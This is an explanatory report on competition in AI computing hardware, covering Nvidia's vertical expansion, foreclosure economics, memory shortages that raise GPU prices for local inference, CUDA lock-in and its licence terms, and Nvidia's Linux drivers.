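Google used to offer TPUs only for rent through its own cloud, but in 2026 it began selling them to other companies. Anthropic is an early outside customer. Meta is due to install TPUs in its own data centres, Oracle plans to offer them in its cloud from 2027, and OpenAI plans to buy them. Google is also developing TorchTPU, software meant to make PyTorch programs run well on TPUs. Amazon has also begun selling its own accelerators.

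These sales bring TPUs closer to meeting the first condition for an open platform, that people can buy the machine, but so far the buyers are large companies. Individuals and most universities still cannot buy a TPU. Sales to cloud companies could help them indirectly, because customers could then change provider without changing their programs.

The sales may also give large AI developers more bargaining power over Nvidia. OpenAI, for example, has spread its announced deals across several suppliers. State of AI, an annual survey of the industry, compiled these deals in gigawatts, the electrical power that the machines will draw. As of October 2026, they included at least 10 gigawatts from Nvidia, 10 of OpenAI's own chips made with Broadcom, 6 from AMD, about 2 of Amazon's Trainium and 0.75 from the start-up Cerebras. Nvidia's share is about 35% of the total. These are plans for the years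 ahead, and the Nvidia figure rests on a letter of intent, which is weaker than a firm order.

### How Nvidia expanded beyond the chip

Nvidia has expanded from accelerators into the equipment around them. Large AI systems need thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, and Nvidia sells the switches and cables that connect them. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's data-centre business imply networking revenue of about $3.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 and about $20.4 billion in the first nine months of the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Over the same nine months, accelerators and the computers built around them still brought in more than five times as much.

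Nvidia also increasingly sells complete systems. For its H100 chips, one 2023 estimate put servers that Nvidia assembled itself at 20% of its data-centre revenue, with companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembling most of the rest. Buyers of the next generation, Blackwell, mostly chose the NVL72, a rack containing 72 GPUs, 36 of Nvidia's own CPUs and Nvidia's networking equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates its price at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while a GPU alone costs $30,000–40,000. Other companies still assemble some of these racks, but they choose fewer of the parts.

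Nvidia has added cooling and storage to its products, and in September 2026 it entered the PC market with a chip for laptops. In December 2025 it also absorbed a competitor, Groq, the start-up behind the inference chip that Nvidia now sells. Groq had been the most frequently cited start-up chipmaker in AI research papers, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which treats the deal as an acquisition. Groq described it as a non-exclusive licence, with its founder and other staff moving to Nvidia. The OECD warns that companies can extend their market power through such hires and partnerships because these may fall below the thresholds for notifying authorities of a merger. Nvidia's move to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, would give it a place much higher in the stack.

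Nvidia earns little directly from software: its software and cloud services together brought in about $2 billion in 2024, against roughly $100 billion for its computing business as a whole. CUDA, its programming system, is worth far more to the company than that revenue, because programs written for it create demand for Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia also supports some of its customers financially. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia runs its own cloud service mostly on chips that it sells to other cloud companies and then rents back, which guarantees those companies rental income from part of what they buy. When Nvidia and OpenAI announced their letter of intent in September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems came into use. Such an arrangement can speed up construction when the supplier has more cash than the customer, but it also makes demand harder to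 judge, because some of the money that customers spend on Nvidia's chips comes from Nvidia. Investment would shut out competitors if the customer had to promise not to buy from them, but OpenAI has since signed large contracts with several.

### When common ownership lowers prices and when it shuts out rivals

Suppose a chip maker and the cloud company it sells to both have no rivals. Users buy 100 − P units at price P, and the only cost to either company is the price w that the cloud company pays the chip maker per unit. The cloud company earns (P − w)(100 − P), which is highest at P = (100 + w)/2, so it sells (100 − w)/2 units. The chip maker therefore earns w(100 − w)/2, which is highest at w = 50. The cloud company pays 50 per unit and charges users 75.

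If one company owns both layers, it earns P(100 − P), which is highest at a price of 50. Users pay a third less and buy twice as much, and the company earns 2,500, compared with 1,875 for the two separate companies combined. The economist Joseph Spengler described this effect in 1950. It is called double marginalisation, or a double mark-up, because each separate monopolist adds its own margin without considering the sales the other loses as a result.

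Common ownership can also have the opposite effect. A company that owns a bottleneck, an input that others need and cannot get elsewhere, can deny it to the rivals of its own business. Economists call this foreclosure. Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, whose work Akimitsu cites, analysed a chip maker that supplies two competing cloud companies through private contracts. Suppose each cloud company pays a fixed fee for an agreed number of chips. Total profit is highest if the chip maker sells 50 units in all. But once one cloud company has signed, the chip maker can earn more by selling extra chips to the other, and the first bears the loss when the price falls. Each cloud company expects this and won't pay a monopoly fee, so they end up with about 33 units each, and users pay about 33 per unit. If the chip maker buys one cloud company and cuts off the other, it can hold sales to 50 units and raise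 the price to 50.

| Situation | Price to users | Units sold | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip maker sells to one cloud company | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| The same two companies have one owner | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| One chip maker sells privately to two competing cloud companies | 33 | 67 | 2,222 |
| The chip maker buys one of them and cuts off the other | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

The integrated company charges 50 in both cases. Whether users gain or lose depends on how much competition there was before the merger. A merger removes a double mark-up only if both layers were already charging well above cost. If several cloud companies buy chips at a publicly posted price of 50 and compete until they also charge users 50, there is only one mark-up, so the merger removes nothing. Companies can sometimes avoid a double mark-up without merging. If the chip maker sells its chips at cost and takes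 a fixed fee, the cloud company has no reason to charge more than 50.

Google's and Amazon's move into chips is fairly easy to defend, because a cloud company that makes its own accelerators avoids Nvidia's high margin, although it still pays one to Broadcom or a similar partner. Competition among cloud companies determines how much of the saving reaches customers. By the same argument, Nvidia has less reason to own a large cloud company, because cloud infrastructure is already one of the less concentrated layers. The case for its expansion into networking is mixed. One seller of GPUs and switches may charge less for the pair than two sellers with market power would, but if the GPUs work best with Nvidia's own switches, makers of other switches may lose customers they could have won on quality.

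A company that attempts foreclosure also loses sales to the rivals it cuts off. Google's decision to sell TPUs to Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI suggests that it expects to earn more by supplying competing model developers than by holding them back. That could change if the rivals became a greater threat. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. A developer is better protected if it has long contracts, several suppliers and programs that run on more than one kind of chip. The threat of foreclosure therefore depends partly on software, because a rival accelerator is no real alternative for a customer who would have to rewrite everything to use it.

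Long-term relationships complicate the choice further. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, modelled a company that develops an AI model and another that adapts it for users. In the first period, the adapting company gains experience that makes later adaptation cheaper. In the second period, a rival model appears. If the two companies merge, the fee between them disappears, so they adapt the model more thoroughly and learn more. But the merged company must use its own model, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues found that the merger benefits the companies and their users when experience with one model is valuable enough, and can harm them when it is not.

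This theoretical result depends on the merged company giving up rival models entirely. In practice, cloud companies often sell their own accelerators alongside Nvidia's, so their customers keep more choice. Applied to hardware, Xu and colleagues' argument suggests that if engineers could transfer their experience from one maker's chips to another's, tying a customer to a single supplier would bring smaller benefits to offset the lost choice.

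A chip shortage can have some of the effects of foreclosure even if no supplier refuses to sell. The OECD notes that demand for AI hardware often exceeds supply, and a supplier with too few chips has to decide whose orders to fill first. It can favour its own business, or a customer it has invested in, while charging everyone the same price. Nvidia has also secured a large amount of advanced manufacturing capacity through its long relationship with TSMC, which is then unavailable to other chip designers. Competition authorities have taken little action over the supply of AI computing so far, though some investigations are under way.

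Smaller buyers are in the weakest position when suppliers allocate limited capacity. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory for both ordinary PCs and accelerators, and AI companies can pay far more for it than home computer buyers can.

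## What AI demand does to the computers people can buy

AI companies are buying memory that could otherwise go into home computers, and home users now need more of it. Local inference, or running a trained model on a machine the user owns, usually depends more on memory than on processing speed, because a model that does not fit in fast memory runs very slowly or not at all.

### What a home computer can run

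The space that a model's weights need is easy to calculate:

size in gigabytes (GB) = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, a technique called quantisation, cuts that to 35 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The program also needs a few gigabytes for the conversation.

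Speed depends on bandwidth, the number of gigabytes that the processor can read from memory each second. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model every parameter contributes to every token, so the processor has to read all the weights again each time:

highest possible speed in tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ size

The main memory of an ordinary new PC delivers roughly 100 GB a second. At that rate a 35 GB model can write at most about three tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. A faster processor would not help, because it would spend the extra time waiting for data.

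A graphics card has its own memory, which is much faster but smaller. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5080* specification gives that card 16 GB, which it can read at about 960 GB a second. The larger RTX 5090 has 32 GB and reads about 1,800 GB a second. If a model is too big for the card, free programs such as llama.cpp can leave the rest in the PC's main memory. The time for each token is then the time to read the part on the card plus the time to read the rest. For the 35 GB model, this gives the following limits:

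| Machine | On the card | In main memory | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC without a graphics card | none | 35 GB | 2.9 tokens a second |
| PC with an RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 19 GB | 4.8 tokens a second |
| PC with an RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 3 GB | 21 tokens a second |

The 5080 reads its memory almost ten times as fast as the PC reads its own, but it adds only two tokens a second because more than half of the model is still in the PC's slower memory. Even with the 5090, reading the last 3 GB of the model from the PC's memory takes longer than reading the first 32 GB from the card. The amount of memory on a card therefore matters at least as much as the speed of its chip.

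Mixture-of-experts models divide many of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. The machine must still hold all the parameters, since any group may be needed next, but it reads only the active ones. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 336 GB, but the processor reads only about 18.5 GB for each token. Such a model suits a computer with a very large amount of moderately fast memory, but most home computers have too little memory.

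Older free software could run on weaker computers. In *Programming used to be free*, the programmer purplesyringa recalls learning to program in the 2010s on discarded PCs, with free compilers and online tutorials. A compiler that took two minutes on a good computer might take five on a poor one, but it finished. A language model is unusable on a computer without enough memory. Free trials and student plans did not suit a child who could neither pay nor prove eligibility. The programmer is unsure whether AI models will become central to programming. If they do, the first condition for an open platform, that people can buy the machine, will be harder for beginners to meet than it was when Torvalds bought a PC.

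### How data centres raise the price of a PC

High-bandwidth memory, the memory on a graphics card and the main memory of a PC are all forms of DRAM, and the same three companies make nearly all of it. When they use more of their factories for high-bandwidth memory, they have less capacity for the other two. Micron told investors in 2024 that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory took about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard PC memory.

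AI companies also reserve supply years ahead. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, the company's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mainly for memory, and about $267 billion of that falls before the end of January 2029. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, and said that prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. She attributed the scarcity "in large part" to the AI buildout. Her statement is strong evidence because Nvidia gains most from the buildout, although she also had a reason to present the shortage as a sign of healthy demand.

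Chip makers then have to decide which products get the scarce parts. S&P Global (2026) put the gross margin on Nvidia's gaming products at 58.46%, compared with 75% for the company as a whole. Nvidia does not publish a gaming margin, so the first figure is best read as an estimate. Each dollar spent on making gaming products therefore brings in about $1.41 of gross profit, compared with $3 across the whole company. Profit per gigabyte of memory would be a better guide than profit per dollar of production cost, but the large gap still suggests that Nvidia earns more by sending memory to data centres.

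Home users are a small part of Nvidia's business. Its GeForce graphics cards and related PC products brought in $4.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. That was 7.5% of the company's revenue. A year later, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, with $107.6 billion (93%) from data centres. The remaining 7% came from home PCs, workstations, cars and robots combined.

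Nvidia reported in August 2026 that consumer PC sales had slowed because of the cost of memory and complete systems. The PC market had grown strongly at the end of 2025, according to IDC figures cited in Wccftech's *RTX 50 Series Supply Crisis Explained*. Wccftech attributed part of the rush for graphics cards to fears about tariffs, so some of those customers were probably buying early, which may have contributed to the later slowdown.

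### Graphics cards in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 and 5090 in January 2025. Both cards disappeared from its online store that September, and customers guessed that Nvidia had stopped making them. Nvidia replied that its own-brand Founders Edition cards were limited products that sometimes sold out and came back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia confirms its recently delisted RTX 50 series Founders Edition cards*.

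Similar rumours spread in January 2026 about the 16 GB versions of two cheaper cards, the 5060 Ti and 5070 Ti. This time Nvidia mentioned memory, telling The Escapist (*Nvidia and Asus shutdown reports that the 16GB RTX 5060 Ti*) and other outlets that memory supply was constrained but that it was still shipping every GeForce model. Asus, which sells cards built around Nvidia's chips, also denied discontinuing the two cards.

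The shortage became much worse in the autumn. On 10 October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* carried an unconfirmed report that Nvidia had stopped making the 5090 to favour data-centre and professional products. A week later the card was missing from Nvidia's US store and cost $8,500 on Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. Jeff Fisher, who runs Nvidia's GeForce business, denied at an event in Taipei that the company had discontinued the card. He acknowledged that supply and production capacity were tight, according to Lilly's (2026) *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*, which relied on a translation of Taiwanese press coverage.

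The 5080 disappeared from Nvidia's store at the end of October. Nvidia again said the card was still available but in short supply, according to CriticalPixel's *RTX 5080 Vanishes From Nvidia's Store as Prices Hit $2,000* (2026), which cited the games site IGN. WinFuture's *Nach RTX 5090* (2026) noted that by 1 November the store was showing the Founders Editions of both cards again, though nobody could buy them.

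Shops were charging far more than the launch prices. *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) gives the US price of the 5080, and TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* gives the US price of the 5090. The German prices come from WinFuture.

| Card and country | Launch price | Price in autumn 2026 | Multiple of launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080, United States | $999 | $2,000 | 2.0 |
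| RTX 5080, Germany | €1,169 | at least €1,850 | 1.6 |
| RTX 5090, United States | $1,999 | $7,680 (one Amazon listing) | 3.8 |
| RTX 5090, Germany | €2,330 | more than €8,000 | 3.4 |

Higher memory prices cannot explain all of this. At launch, the 5080 and 5090 both cost about $62 per gigabyte of memory in the United States. If memory accounted for the whole $1,000 increase in the 5080's price, the 5090, which has twice as much of the same type, should have gone up by about $2,000. It went up by almost $5,700. Buyers seem to have been competing for the few cards with 32 GB, which TechRadar describes as attractive for local AI work. The 5090's Amazon asking price may exaggerate the increase, because another retailer, B&H, listed two versions at about $4,500 and $4,600, though it had neither in stock.

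TechRadar also found no 5090 desktops readily available from HP's or Lenovo's US stores. Dell still sold them, starting at about $10,500 in TechRadar's examples, and those from smaller PC makers cost $9,000 to $9,850 at Best Buy.

WinFuture relayed a report that Nvidia was planning an RTX 5080 with 24 GB of memory, for release in December or January. At 4 bits, that would have increased the size of the largest AI model that fits on the card from about 32 billion parameters to 48 billion. Ten days later Lilly (2026), in *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?*, reported that Nvidia had dropped the plan because of the cost of memory and gone back to the 16 GB version. Nvidia has confirmed neither report.

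### Are companies pushing people into the cloud on purpose?

Many customers suspect a motive beyond cost. TechRadar quoted one gamer in the headline of *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super GPU is canned, rumor claims*: "They don't want to sell you powerful cards, it's that simple". In the self-published essay *The Great Recentralization*, Anderson (2026) describes a general shift of computing from personal machines to data centres and writes that "none of this is accidental".

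Computers could be scarce in stores because companies are short of parts, because they are using the parts they have in their most profitable products, or because they are withholding hardware so that people have to rent computing power. Scarcity is poor evidence for any one of these explanations, since all three would cause it.

There is good evidence that the shortage is real. Nvidia has disclosed its memory commitments and warned investors that higher memory costs would reduce its margins. It also lacks enough products for the cloud companies that supposedly benefit. Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, but that Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. Other companies have also raised gaming hardware prices, according to TweakTown. If Nvidia alone were holding cards back, AMD and Intel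 could win its customers with cheaper ones.

There is also good evidence that Nvidia has a commercial reason to favour data centres, where it earns more. Even if the report about 5090 production was true, moving the chips to professional cards would be a normal response to higher profits, and Nvidia would not need to care whether gamers ended up using a cloud service. More factory output would end a shortage, but it would not by itself remove this incentive, which lasts as long as data-centre buyers pay more for the same parts.

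Evidence of intent would be something like an internal document showing that a company held back cards it could have sold at a good profit. The public case against Nvidia consists mainly of missing listings, high prices and unconfirmed production reports. The September 2025 episode shows that a missing listing proves little. High shop prices are ambiguous too, because retailers and independent sellers set them and may keep much of the increase. TechRadar also carried a report that AI server builders were buying 5090s by the pallet, with a warning that the photographs behind it might be AI-generated.

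Nvidia has a growing financial interest in rented computing. Under new agreements with some smaller cloud companies, it guarantees them a minimum income and takes a share of their rental revenue above that level. Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, told investors that the company gets "paid twice", once for the hardware and again for its use. This gives Nvidia a motive to prefer renting, but the agreements serve AI developers and businesses, and no evidence connects the agreements to the supply of gaming cards. Separately, plaintiffs have sued memory makers, alleging that they colluded to fix prices.

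Anderson's argument is stronger on the design of consumer products. Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs have an AI processor and at least 16 GB of memory, but their Copilot key opens a service that runs in Microsoft's data centres. Apple runs a model of about 3 billion parameters on its devices and sends harder requests to its own servers or, with the user's permission, to ChatGPT. Both companies chose these designs deliberately, and people tend to stay with the default, as Zittrain pointed out about app stores. But memory limits explain much of the design. A 16 GB PC that used all its memory for a 4-bit model could hold only 32 billion parameters, while Anderson puts the leading models at 400 billion to 1.5 trillion, the largest of which would need 750 GB.

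Cost also favours the cloud, even if nobody planned it that way, because a company can keep an accelerator busy by sharing it among many customers, while a home card is idle for most of the day. The $7,680 price of a 5090 in Amazon's listing would pay for 32 years of a chatbot subscription at $20 a month. The card's launch price would have paid for a little over eight years. The shortage has made the cloud's existing cost advantage much larger. People who want privacy, work offline or need to modify a model still have reasons to own the hardware, but they now pay far more for it.

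### Why the squeeze may ease

Small models are becoming more useful. Anderson concedes that the open-weight models people can run at home are about one generation behind the best closed ones on the hardest tasks. If that gap stays constant, a computer with the same memory will run better models each year. Phones already run small models, and Google's Gemini Nano is on more than 140 million Android devices. Better compression, such as Microsoft's BitNet design, could also help. BitNet stores about 1.58 bits per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 14 GB and fit on an RTX 5080. However, developers have to train a model in this form from the start, so BitNet cannot shrink existing models.

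Buyers can also choose a desktop with unified memory, which the processor and graphics chip share. Anderson prices an Apple Mac Studio with 512 GB at about $9,500 in the spring of 2026, or about $19 per gigabyte. The 5090 on Amazon cost $240 per gigabyte, though its memory is about twice as fast. The Mac can hold all of DeepSeek V3 at 4 bits. Anderson says, without citing a source, that it runs the model at roughly six tokens a second, which may be too low. Apple rates the machine's memory at 819 GB a second, which would allow up to 44 tokens a second if each token requires reading 18.5 GB of active parameters.

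Nvidia also sells a machine of this kind, the DGX Spark, a small desktop with 128 GB of unified memory that went on sale in October 2025 at $3,999. TweakTown noted that Nvidia promoted running popular models locally in its results for the summer of 2026, and Fisher's reassurance about the 5090 came at the launch of RTX Spark, Nvidia's chip for PCs. Nvidia would be unlikely to do this if it were trying to end local AI. But these computers use the same scarce DRAM as everything else, so the shortage can affect them too, and $4,000 is still a lot of money for a student.

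Earlier shortages of memory and graphics cards ended. DRAM prices rose steeply from 2016 to 2018 and fell by more than half in 2019. Graphics cards became scarce again in 2021, partly because people used them to mine cryptocurrency, and became easier to buy in 2022 as mining declined. Memory makers then lost billions of dollars in 2023 because they had more chips than customers wanted. When prices are high, several companies usually build new factories at once.

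The present shortage may last longer because the largest buyers have signed contracts for years ahead. Kress expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. If spending on AI fell sharply, memory could become cheap much sooner. Until prices fall, people who cannot afford an Nvidia card may find a cheaper one from AMD or Intel, but many AI programs run best, or only, on Nvidia's.

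## How programs become tied to one maker's chips

A language model spends most of its running time on matrix multiplication, which combines two large tables of numbers into a third. In PyTorch, a free framework, a programmer writes `A @ B` to multiply two matrices, whatever brand of chip the computer contains. Programs become tied to one maker in the software layers beneath PyTorch. On Nvidia's GPUs, most of those layers belong to CUDA, which includes a programming language based on C++, a compiler, libraries and debugging tools.

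### One multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

Suppose both matrices are already in the memory of an Nvidia card. PyTorch checks where they are and what type of number they contain, then picks a matching routine. PyTorch is free software, so anyone may change this step, and other chip makers have added routines for their own hardware.

For an ordinary matrix multiplication on an Nvidia card, PyTorch calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. Nvidia documents what a program must supply to each routine and what it gets back, but does not publish the source code. A rival can write a library that accepts the same calls, but only Nvidia can change cuBLAS.

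Nvidia ships cuBLAS already compiled, but programmers who write their own GPU routines have to compile them, usually with Nvidia's compiler, nvcc. Although nvcc is proprietary, it builds on LLVM, a free set of compiler parts. The free compiler Clang can also compile CUDA source code.

Both compilers first produce PTX, an intermediate code for an idealised GPU. Nvidia publishes the PTX specification, so anyone can write a compiler that produces PTX, but Nvidia alone decides what it contains. A closed Nvidia program then turns PTX into machine code, the instructions for one real generation of GPU. Machine code changes between generations, and Nvidia publishes little more about it than a list of instruction names.

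The user driver, a closed library that runs alongside the program, loads the machine code onto the card and puts the job in a queue. If a program has no machine code for the card but does contain PTX, the driver compiles the PTX when the program runs. This lets a CUDA program run on GPUs that did not exist when it was written.

The kernel driver runs inside the operating system. It has already set up the queue and divided the card's memory between programs, so it does little for each multiplication. Firmware on the card manages power, clock speed and memory. The GPU runs this firmware only if Nvidia has digitally signed it, so the card's owner cannot replace it with their own version.

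| Layer | What it does | Open, documented or closed | Who can replace it on an Nvidia card |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Picks a routine for the device | Free software | Anyone |
| cuBLAS | Supplies the multiplication routine | Documented calls, closed code | Anyone who writes a library with the same calls |
| nvcc | Turns CUDA source code into PTX | Closed, with some free parts | Anyone; Clang is a free substitute |
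| PTX | Describes the routine for many generations of GPU | Documented | Only Nvidia |
| Machine code | Runs on one generation of GPU | Mostly undocumented | Outsiders, after working out the instructions |
| User driver | Loads the routine and queues the job | Documented calls, closed code | Only Nvidia, for CUDA programs |
| Kernel driver | Sets up queues and memory | Open source on Linux since 2022 | Anyone |
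| Firmware | Manages the card's power, clock speed and memory | Closed and signed | Only Nvidia |

### What makes CUDA hard to leave

A matrix routine is easy to write but hard to make fast. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications and about as many additions. A card that performs 50 trillion operations a second, roughly the speed of an RTX 5080 on 16-bit numbers, could finish in under 3 milliseconds. But if the routine fetched both numbers from the card's memory before every multiplication, it would read about 275 GB, which takes 0.29 seconds at 960 GB a second, about a hundred times as long.

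Fast libraries avoid this by dividing the matrices into blocks that fit in the small, very fast memory inside the processor, so that each number they fetch is used in many multiplications. The method is widely known, but the best block size depends on the chip, the type of number and the shape of the matrices, so engineers have to tune many versions of the same routine for each generation of chips. A competitor has to repeat that work for its own chips.

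Programmers also write their own GPU routines, called kernels. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up the step in which a Transformer relates each piece of text to the others. Its developers released it in 2022 as CUDA code. A PyTorch program that uses only standard operations may run on another maker's chip with few changes, but a single custom kernel can keep it from running there until someone writes a replacement.

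When a model runs on many chips, the need for fast communication between them also ties it to one maker. In one common method, the chips pass data around a ring until each has the sum of all the chips' numbers. If N chips each hold M gigabytes, each chip sends 2 × (N − 1) / N × M gigabytes. With eight chips holding 10 GB each, that is 17.5 GB per chip. Nvidia's NVLink connection can carry about 900 GB a second out of a Blackwell GPU, so the exchange takes at least about 0.02 seconds. Over an ordinary 400-gigabit network link, it takes at least 0.35 seconds. Nvidia publishes the source code of NCCL, the library that manages such exchanges, but anyone who adapts it to other chips still needs connections as fast as NVLink to match its speed.

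Developers' skills also tie programs to one maker's chips. Nvidia's Nsight tools let developers find out which routine is slow and why, and people who have learned to read the results on one maker's chips have to learn again on another's. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, points out that much of the knowledge about getting the most from scarce hardware is tacit, so people can't learn it from a manual. So many scripts use "cuda" as the device name that AMD's version of PyTorch accepts it too.

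A model's design can also tie it to one maker's chips. In a letter to the US commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) cited Nvidia records showing that the company's staff had helped DeepSeek through "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The full training of DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours, which the committee called less than US developers typically need. The committee was concerned about export controls, but the case also shows how a developer can save money by designing a model around one maker's chips. Those savings may shrink on other hardware. DeepSeek's work with Huawei on programming tools suggests that a developer with enough engineers can still switch to other chips.

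### What the CUDA licence forbids

Programmers who install the CUDA toolkit accept Nvidia's end user licence agreement (*EULA*, 2026), which also covers the driver, the Nsight tools for Windows and the documentation. One clause prohibits them from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling the toolkit's output "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". That output includes the PTX and machine code that developers compile from their own source code.

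Tom's Hardware reported that the clause first appeared in the licence files installed with CUDA 11.6, and credited a software engineer called Longhorn with noticing it. The outlet read the clause as aimed at ZLUDA, a program that lets CUDA software run on other makers' GPUs, and at some Chinese GPU companies.

The restriction depends on purpose, so developers may disassemble their own compiled program to find out why it runs slowly on an Nvidia card. The clause also lets them adapt their original source code and compile it with another company's tools. It therefore does little to stop someone who has the source code and is willing to do the work. It matters most to people who have only the compiled program and so cannot recompile it.

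Other cases are less clear. PTX is readable text with a public specification, so software that converts it may not need to decompile or disassemble anything. A court might still call this reverse engineering. Someone who receives a compiled program but never installs the toolkit may not have accepted the contract.

A shorter clause, which may be broader, licenses the toolkit for developing applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". On a plain reading, a developer who compiles a program with nvcc for customers to run on AMD cards breaks this rule, even if nobody decompiles anything. The licence also covers documentation as part of the toolkit, so it is unclear how freely a rival's engineers may use Nvidia's manuals to write a competing library.

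Nvidia allows developers to use CUDA for open source programs, but they may not combine it with code whose licence would require Nvidia to disclose the toolkit's source or let others modify it. Some free software licences, such as the GNU General Public License, impose such conditions on programs that include code they cover.

Nvidia can also end the licence if a user sues the company over the toolkit, or if Nvidia decides that continued use of the toolkit is no longer commercially viable. The user must then stop using the toolkit and destroy every copy, although programs the user has already distributed are unaffected. Nvidia has a commercial reason not to do this to its customers in general. Free software licences give developers more security, because a project that loses its original maker can continue with the code it has.

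### When switching pays

Whether these ties amount to lock-in depends on how much a customer would gain by leaving. Switching pays if:

yearly saving × years of use > porting cost + expected losses from bugs and delay

An imaginary company spends $10 million a year on Nvidia computing, and a rival offers to do the same work for $7 million (all figures here are illustrative). Over three years, the company would save $9 million. Porting the software would take ten engineers a year at $300,000 each, or $3 million. The company expects the move to delay a product by two months, at $1.5 million a month, which adds another $3 million. It also sees a 20% chance of a serious fault that would cost $5 million, which adds an expected $1 million. Switching therefore costs $7 million in all, so the company should switch, with an expected gain of $2 million.

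A company half the size with the same software would also pay $7 million to port it but would save only $4.5 million, so it is better off staying with Nvidia. Switching breaks even at a computing budget of about $7.8 million a year. Porting costs depend mainly on the amount of software, while savings grow with the number of chips, so lock-in affects smaller companies most. However, a small company that runs only standard PyTorch operations might be able to switch for very little.

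The condition also shows how much extra the current supplier can charge. Spread over three years, the $7 million cost of leaving is about $2.3 million a year. The larger company therefore has no reason to leave until Nvidia charges more than $9.3 million a year, a third above the rival's price. For the smaller company, whose rival offer is $3.5 million, the limit is $5.8 million a year, or two thirds above. This may help explain how Nvidia keeps its profit margin so high while competitors sell cheaper chips.

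Porting costs vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire* reported that moving programs from CUDA to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, takes several months and hundreds of developers. It also reported complaints about CANN's unstable performance and poor documentation, which Huawei has acknowledged and is trying to fix. Such faults raise both the porting cost and the expected losses. Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 a line covers only the rewriting.

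The formula leaves out some practical effects. A company that keeps its old chips has to maintain two versions of its software, which reduces the yearly saving. But a port can be worth paying for even if the company never moves, because a credible threat to leave may win a discount. Tools that make porting cheaper, such as Google's TorchTPU, would therefore also help customers who stay.

### Nvidia and Linux

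Nvidia's relationship with Linux developers was bad for years. In 2012 Torvalds called Nvidia "the single worst company we've ever dealt with", though *Quote of the day by Linux creator Linus Torvalds* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) notes that much had changed since. Nvidia supplied a Linux driver, but the main part was closed, so Linux developers could not find or fix its faults, or adapt it when they changed Linux. A faulty kernel driver can crash the whole computer.

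Volunteers had been writing a free driver, Nouveau, since the mid-2000s, largely by observing how Nvidia's own driver controlled the hardware. Their work became harder in 2014, when Nvidia began requiring its signature on more of the firmware in its cards. Without suitable signed firmware, Nouveau could not raise the clock speed of many newer cards, so those cards ran far below their potential.

In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel driver under two free software licences. According to TechPowerUp (2022), Nvidia considered the code ready for data centres, but its GeForce and workstation support was only "alpha quality". *NVIDIA Surprises with Open Source GPU Kernel Modules* reported that the user-mode driver remained closed. The open kernel driver used the same firmware and CUDA software as the closed one. Two years later, Nvidia announced that it would move fully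 to the open version, starting with its R560 driver series (ADMIN Magazine's *NVIDIA Announces Full Transition to Open Source GPU Kernel Modules*).

Nvidia's driver documentation now lists Blackwell and later GPUs as working only with the open kernel driver. Some data-centre features, including one that protects data while the GPU is using it, also require the open version. With the open driver, Linux developers can read and repair the part of Nvidia's driver that runs inside the kernel.

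But much of the work now happens in firmware. Since the Turing generation of 2018, Nvidia's GPUs have contained a small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which carries out tasks that the kernel driver used to do. According to Nvidia's earlier documentation, the open driver cannot support older cards because they lack a GSP. The technical blog threedots.ovh found that the main file of the closed kernel driver was 44 MB and its open counterpart 6.3 MB. Some of the difference is firmware for other parts of the card, which the closed file also contains, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much code has moved.

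Nvidia's closed GSP firmware for three generations of GeForce cards takes up 62 MB, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. AMD, whose Linux drivers are largely free software, also supplies its firmware only in compiled form. In Phoronix's comparison, AMD's files for more than a decade of GPUs came to 80 MB.

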